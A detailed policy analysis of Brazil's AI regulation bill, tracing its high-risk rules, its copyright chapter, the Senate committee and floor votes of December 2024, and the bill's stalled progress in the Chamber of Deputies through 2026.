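Suppose a retailer buys software that scores job applications and automatically rejects the lowest-scoring ones. Recruitment and screening are on the high-risk list, even if the software is not the deciding factor. The software company is the developer and the retailer is the applier. Both must complete an impact assessment before introducing the system, and it should examine whether the scores disadvantage particular groups. If the software lowers scores for gaps in employment, it could disadvantage mothers without using any information about sex.

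The retailer must tell applicants clearly that the process is automated and how to exercise their rights. A rejected applicant can ask why the software gave them a low score, challenge the result and request human review. If the retailer refuses or gives a useless answer, Article 11 lets the applicant go to the competent administrative body or to court, alone or as part of a collective action. The administrative body would probably be the ANPD, since retail has no regulator of its own. If the employer were a bank, the central bank might claim the case, although it regulates banking rather than hiring.

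None of this entitles the applicant to the job. A court could award compensation for unlawful discrimination, and a regulator could fine the retailer or suspend the system, but a reviewer who looks at the application properly may still reject it. The reviewer may also just trust the score. Gomes raised this risk in November, when he refused to remove human-supervised court systems from the high-risk list because people can rely too heavily on AI output.

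At the meeting on 5 December, Humberto Costa warned of a hiring algorithm set to admit only white candidates, and of app workers who already lose access to work without knowing why. He wanted workers to have an explicit right to human review, which the text did not fully provide. Article 6 fills much of this gap, because dismissal and evaluation are also high-risk uses. The labour provisions that Gomes deleted would have given workers a firmer guarantee, because it would not have depended on a system staying on the high-risk list.

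### Copyright

Article 62 requires developers that use protected works to build AI systems to publish a summary of those works on an easily accessible website, leaving out trade secrets. Articles 64 and 65 let rights holders refuse the use of their works and require companies to pay for works they use in data mining, training or development. Zanatta and Rielli explain that a company that stops using a work after training can still owe damages. Payment must be reasonable and proportionate, taking into account the company's size and the effects on competition. Rights holders can negotiate collectively, but only those who live in Brazil, whether Brazilian or foreign, are entitled to payment.

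Article 63 exempts research organisations, museums, public archives, libraries and educational institutions from these rules if they obtained the works lawfully, have no commercial purpose and use only as much as they need.

Artists campaigned for the chapter. At the meeting on 5 December, Senator Randolfe Rodrigues named signatories of a letter supporting Gomes's report, including the musicians Caetano Veloso, Gilberto Gil, Chico Buarque and Marisa Monte and the actor Fernanda Torres. Costa compared creative work to the iron a metal industry needs and argued that AI companies should not get their raw material for free.

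ABES called the copyright rules the most restrictive in the world and said they would make machine learning unviable in Brazil. It contrasted them with the flexible approaches of Japan, Singapore, Israel and the United States. A joint industry letter, Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), also called them the world's strictest. ABES predicted that the rules would also hurt start-ups using other companies' models and reduce business for data centres. It wanted Congress to deal with copyright in a separate bill or, failing that, to allow commercial data mining and drop the payments.

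Some of this is exaggerated. ABES wrote that the text prohibited commercial mining, but Article 63 only denies commercial users the free exemption. It also said that developers would have to identify every work they used, whereas the approved text requires a summary. This difference may be because ABES was writing on 2 December, before Gomes accepted a late amendment to Article 62. ABES's best argument is that, since only holders living in Brazil receive payment, a developer could save money by leaving Brazilian works out, and the resulting models would contain less information about the country.

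In a September 2025 presentation published by Câmara dos Deputados, the Culture Ministry argued that foreign companies must respect Brazilian copyright law if they want to offer their products in Brazil, wherever they train them. It added that Japan and the European Union were reconsidering their exceptions for data mining. In another presentation published by Câmara dos Deputados, publishers said the chapter's research exemption was so broad that it would destroy any market for training licences and breach the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty.

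Marcos Rogério agreed that creators needed protection but thought the AI bill was the wrong place for it. He warned that courts would have to choose between the newer AI law and Brazil's specialised copyright statute, which could weaken the protection artists wanted. He proposed amending the copyright statute through an urgent bill that Congress could pass alongside the AI law. The two laws could indeed conflict, because the copyright statute generally requires an author's prior permission, whereas the AI bill gives authors a right to refuse, which a company could interpret as permission to use any work until its author objects. A separate bill could have settled the point, but nobody had written one yet, and artists would have had to give up a text that was ready for a vote.

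## The committee vote and what happened to the text afterwards

The committee met at 10:12 on 5 December and finished at 11:30. Gomes read his supplement, and senators congratulated him on it in most of the speeches that followed. They still disagreed about platforms, workers and copyright, but had agreed to leave those issues to the full Senate. The full Senate passed the text five days later without voting separately on any of them.

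### The meeting of 5 December

Viana opened by saying that he had talked to the senators one by one. He said the report might not be everyone's ideal, but it was the one they could agree on. According to Senado Federal's transcript, Gomes ended his reading by thanking organisations that had supported his work, including the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, broadcasters and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. He also thanked CNI, which he said had "indicated convergence" with the text. Both CNI and the Coalizão had criticised the bill, so some of the groups he thanked could accept the text but did not like it much.

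Eight other senators then spoke, according to the minutes published by Senado Federal. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, described the agreement most explicitly. He said government senators would approve the report in committee and reopen some points in the full Senate, above all Amendments 153 and 157, which had taken platforms off the high-risk list and left online content to a specific law. Rogério Carvalho also said there was broad agreement to vote in the committee, and that the remaining differences were not large and could wait for the final vote.

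This order was risky for the government's side because the committee's deletions became the default, and reversing them would require a majority in the full Senate. But with a fight in the committee, Gomes could have lost the opposition's support and the bill could have been delayed again. Chico Rodrigues, from a party allied with the government, said President Lula's administration needed to deliver the bill that day. He thanked a government adviser for suggesting changes throughout the process, so the executive had been involved in the bargaining.

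Humberto Costa called the text balanced and probably the best senators could build at the time. He regretted that it lacked an explicit right to human review for workers, which he considered elementary. He also thought the dispute over information integrity was artificial, because the bill did not deal with people who spread false news. He was concerned with the companies that make AI systems, and argued that someone who asks a system for an article, and perhaps pays for it, should get reliable information. That is a good argument for the deleted Article 31, on generative AI, but not for classifying social media feeds as high-risk.

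Marcos Rogério welcomed the deletions. He read out a phrase about protecting the "reliability, accuracy and consistency" of information and asked who would have the power to decide what was reliable or accurate. He feared a "ministry of truth" and said the executive had already gone some way towards creating one. He thought only elected representatives could legitimately set rules in this area. He also had the courts in mind, since the Supreme Court was then hearing a case about the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's general internet law.

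He was right that a duty to be accurate requires somebody to judge accuracy. But consumer agencies already do this when they decide whether an advertisement is misleading, and few people would call them ministries of truth. He also overstated his victory when he told the committee that the passage was gone. As Gomes explained five days later, the approved text still lists information integrity among the law's foundations in Article 2 and defines it in Article 4. The deletions removed most of the provisions that would have given the idea practical effect.

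The other speeches were even friendlier. Izalci Lucas said Gomes had accepted ten of his amendments, and joked that the law needed a paragraph allowing Congress to change it every week. Zenaide Maia said somebody had faked her face and voice to ask mayors for something, and that some of them had believed it. Rodrigo Cunha, who had missed the reading because of another meeting, did not object when he found that Gomes had rejected most of his amendments.

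Viana then announced that the vote would be symbolic because there was consensus. Before taking it, he made a declaration on behalf of every senator on the committee. "Only those who manipulate fake news fail to defend the integrity of information," he said, adding that the bill would put a stop to irresponsible uses of information online. But the text had just lost several provisions on information integrity, and Marcos Rogério, one of the senators Viana was speaking for, had spent part of the meeting arguing against the concept.

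Viana put the report to a vote, paused and declared it approved, to applause. Randolfe reminded him of two requests for urgent treatment in the full Senate, one from Randolfe and one from Rogério Carvalho. The committee approved both in the same way.

Some accounts call the vote unanimous, as Randolfe did in the full Senate that day. Marcos Rogério described it more exactly as a symbolic vote, with no opposition and no request to vote on any part separately. Viana took no roll call and nobody recorded an objection. The transcript identifies ten senators in the room, including Viana and Gomes, but silence counts as consent in a symbolic vote, so it is impossible to know how many actively supported the text.

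### Urgency now, the vote later

Pacheco wanted the full Senate to pass the bill the same day. Senado Federal's *174ª Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária* (2024), the transcript of that session, shows that the resistance came mainly from senators outside the committee. Plínio Valério objected to deciding such a matter with only 51 senators registered as present. Eduardo Girão said he had not yet had access to the text and was worried about censorship, copyright and a regulatory "super-agency". Jorge Seif said he needed to read a series of changes that party leaders had just made.

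They had reason to complain about the pace. Rogério Marinho, the opposition leader, said he and Marcos Rogério had been working on the bill with Gomes until minutes before the committee voted. The list of accepted amendments that Pacheco read out in the full Senate did not include Amendment 157, which is consistent with its having been added to the text late.

Randolfe suspected that some of those asking for time did not want any regulation of AI at all. Gomes said both sides had arrived "sufficiently annoyed", which he took as a good sign. He also complained that 70% of the colleagues who had commented on the bill or asked him about it since the previous day had got it wrong. He now claimed there had been more than 80 public hearings, although the committee's 14 and the jurists' 12 add up to 26.

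Rogério Carvalho used the debate to press again for the platform provision. After Damares Alves and Magno Malta, both conservative senators, spoke about the dangers children face online, he asked Gomes to meet their concern by classifying large-scale content distribution as high-risk on services that children were likely to use. The proposal was close to his rejected Amendment 189, but it presented a dispute about free speech as one about child protection. Gomes did not take it up.

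Pacheco proposed, as a compromise, that the Senate approve urgency that day and vote on the bill on Tuesday 10 December. The Senate approved urgency in another symbolic vote, and Girão asked for his opposition to be recorded. Marinho said that before the vote on the bill he would talk to Jaques Wagner, the government's leader in the Senate, about an agreement on procedure to make that vote easier.

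### Why the promised fight did not take place

Senators filed 45 more amendments for the full Senate to consider. Esperidião Amin filed 30 of them. One would have replaced the whole bill with a text of 16 articles, and another would have deleted the chapter on the rights of people affected by AI. He later withdrew 14. Costa filed three on 5 December. Amendment 216 dealt with human review for workers, Amendment 217 would have put platforms back on the high-risk list, and Amendment 218 would have restored the deleted parts of Article 15 and Article 31.

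Gomes recommended rejecting all 31 that remained, mostly with the reasons he had given in the committee. After that, an amendment's supporters had one practical way to save it. They could request a separate vote (*destaque*), in which senators decide on one amendment or passage apart from the main text. Senado Federal's procedural record lists three such requests:

- Marcos Rogério's party, the PL, wanted a vote on Amendment 229, by Carlos Portinho, which would have changed or removed copyright rules.
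- The Workers' Party wanted one on Amendment 243, by Rogério Carvalho and others, which Gomes grouped with a proposal about AI systems that put minors at risk or produce explicit content without consent.
- The Progressistas, Amin's party, wanted one on Amendment 239, which would have tightened the criteria for high-risk systems and limited the coordinating authority's powers.

None of the three requests covered Costa's amendments. Amendment 243 may have been another attempt at the narrower platform rule for children, but nobody had formally asked for a vote on restoring the deleted provisions themselves. The fight Randolfe had promised had therefore narrowed before the session reached the bill.

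Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024), the transcript of 10 December, records Gomes thanking Pacheco for confirming a deal, linked to the postponement, under which all sides would withdraw their requests for separate votes. Portinho interrupted the debate to confirm that the deal covered all sides. Gomes said it did, and Portinho immediately withdrew his party's request.

Copyright seems to have been the main reason the Workers' Party accepted the deal. Costa told the Senate that he would still have liked the bill to give workers a right to human review and classify social networks as high-risk. But he said it would be "very good" if there were no separate votes, because guaranteeing copyright was fundamental. He then appealed to the other side's supporters, asking whether the rules would not also protect gospel singers and *sertanejo* (Brazilian country) musicians.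 Without an agreement, he could have asked the Senate to restore the platform rules, but the PL could have asked it to weaken the copyright chapter, and he might have lost both votes. The deal in effect traded the platform rules for copyright protection, though nobody publicly described it that way.

Gomes also made it easier to give way by presenting the Senate's decision as provisional. He said the Chamber could improve the text and the Senate would discuss it again in the first half of 2025. This reassured everyone who had lost something, but the Senate did not discuss the text again in that period.

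### The vote of 10 December

In a last attempt at delay, Girão asked for a special debate the following Monday and named 11 organisations to invite, among them CNI, ABES, the technology association Brasscom and Conselho Digital. The list included no unions, artists' associations or digital-rights groups. Pacheco refused, pointing to the earlier hearings and to a debate on AI that the full Senate had held in June.

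Amin secured one important change. He joked that the SIA looked like George Orwell's Big Brother, and argued that under the constitution only the president can initiate the creation of such a body. Gomes accepted this argument and reworded Article 44 to authorise the executive to create the SIA. The procedural record lists the change as a drafting adjustment, but if the bill became law in this form, a government that disliked it could delay enforcement by not setting up the system.

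Amin also wanted a list of systems that would not count as high-risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment. Much of the list resembled the exemptions in the European Union's AI Act. He suggested that Gomes could pick two or three of his proposals and offer them to the executive as advice, but the record contains no change beyond Article 44.

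The Senate adopted Amendment 199 with that adjustment. The record has no vote tally, but four senators are recorded as voting against it: Cleitinho, Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Because the Senate had replaced the original bill with a new text, its rules required a supplementary round. Nobody offered amendments in that round, so the text became final without another vote. Gomes also had the committee's record corrected to show that Amendments 165 and 183 were fully accepted. These were two of the three amendments that led to the removal of platforms.

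### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, more than three months after passing it. It went to a special committee there, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas as rapporteur. The Chamber can change any part of the text and could reverse the removal of platforms from the high-risk list, but the Senate makes the final decision on the deputies' changes.

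Lobbying has continued in the Chamber, where the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos counted at least 83 visits by lobbyists. The count is evidence of access, but it does not show what the lobbyists asked for or whether any deputy agreed.

By June 2026 Ribeiro was still writing his report. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ruled out voting on the bill that week, Correio do Povo reported in *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. He said progress depended on talks with the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. This is sensible, since the Senate decides last on the bill. Gomes had wanted an understanding between the houses in July 2024, but by December he had reached one only among senators.

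In July 2026 the Chamber postponed its vote again, until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) said companies were stuck in a regulatory vacuum but had to adapt immediately to the Superior Electoral Court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign. The court could impose its rules without waiting for Congress. Senators on both sides had warned about this in 2024, when Rodrigo Cunha said that judges would fill any gaps Congress left.

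The bill was still under discussion in the Chamber on 1 October 2026, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). By then it had 37 other proposals attached, up from seven when it left the Senate committee. Congress was also considering narrower AI bills, including one on the public sector's use of AI and another on monitoring men who abuse women.

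The delay leaves the main compromises of December 2024 formally intact. The Senate's text, the only version that either house has passed, leaves platforms off the high-risk list, includes the copyright chapter and keeps the SIA dependent on the executive. The copyright chapter is probably the most likely to change, since publishers and technology companies both object to it, for opposite reasons. A rapporteur who wants to reassure industry might also limit the powers of the SIA's coordinating authority, as Amin had proposed.

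In early December 2026 the Chamber passed a separate bill on large technology companies. Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, describes rules to increase competition and stop large platforms from favouring their own products. The bill now goes to the Senate. It deals with market power, so it does not settle whether the algorithms that choose what people see online should count as high-risk.
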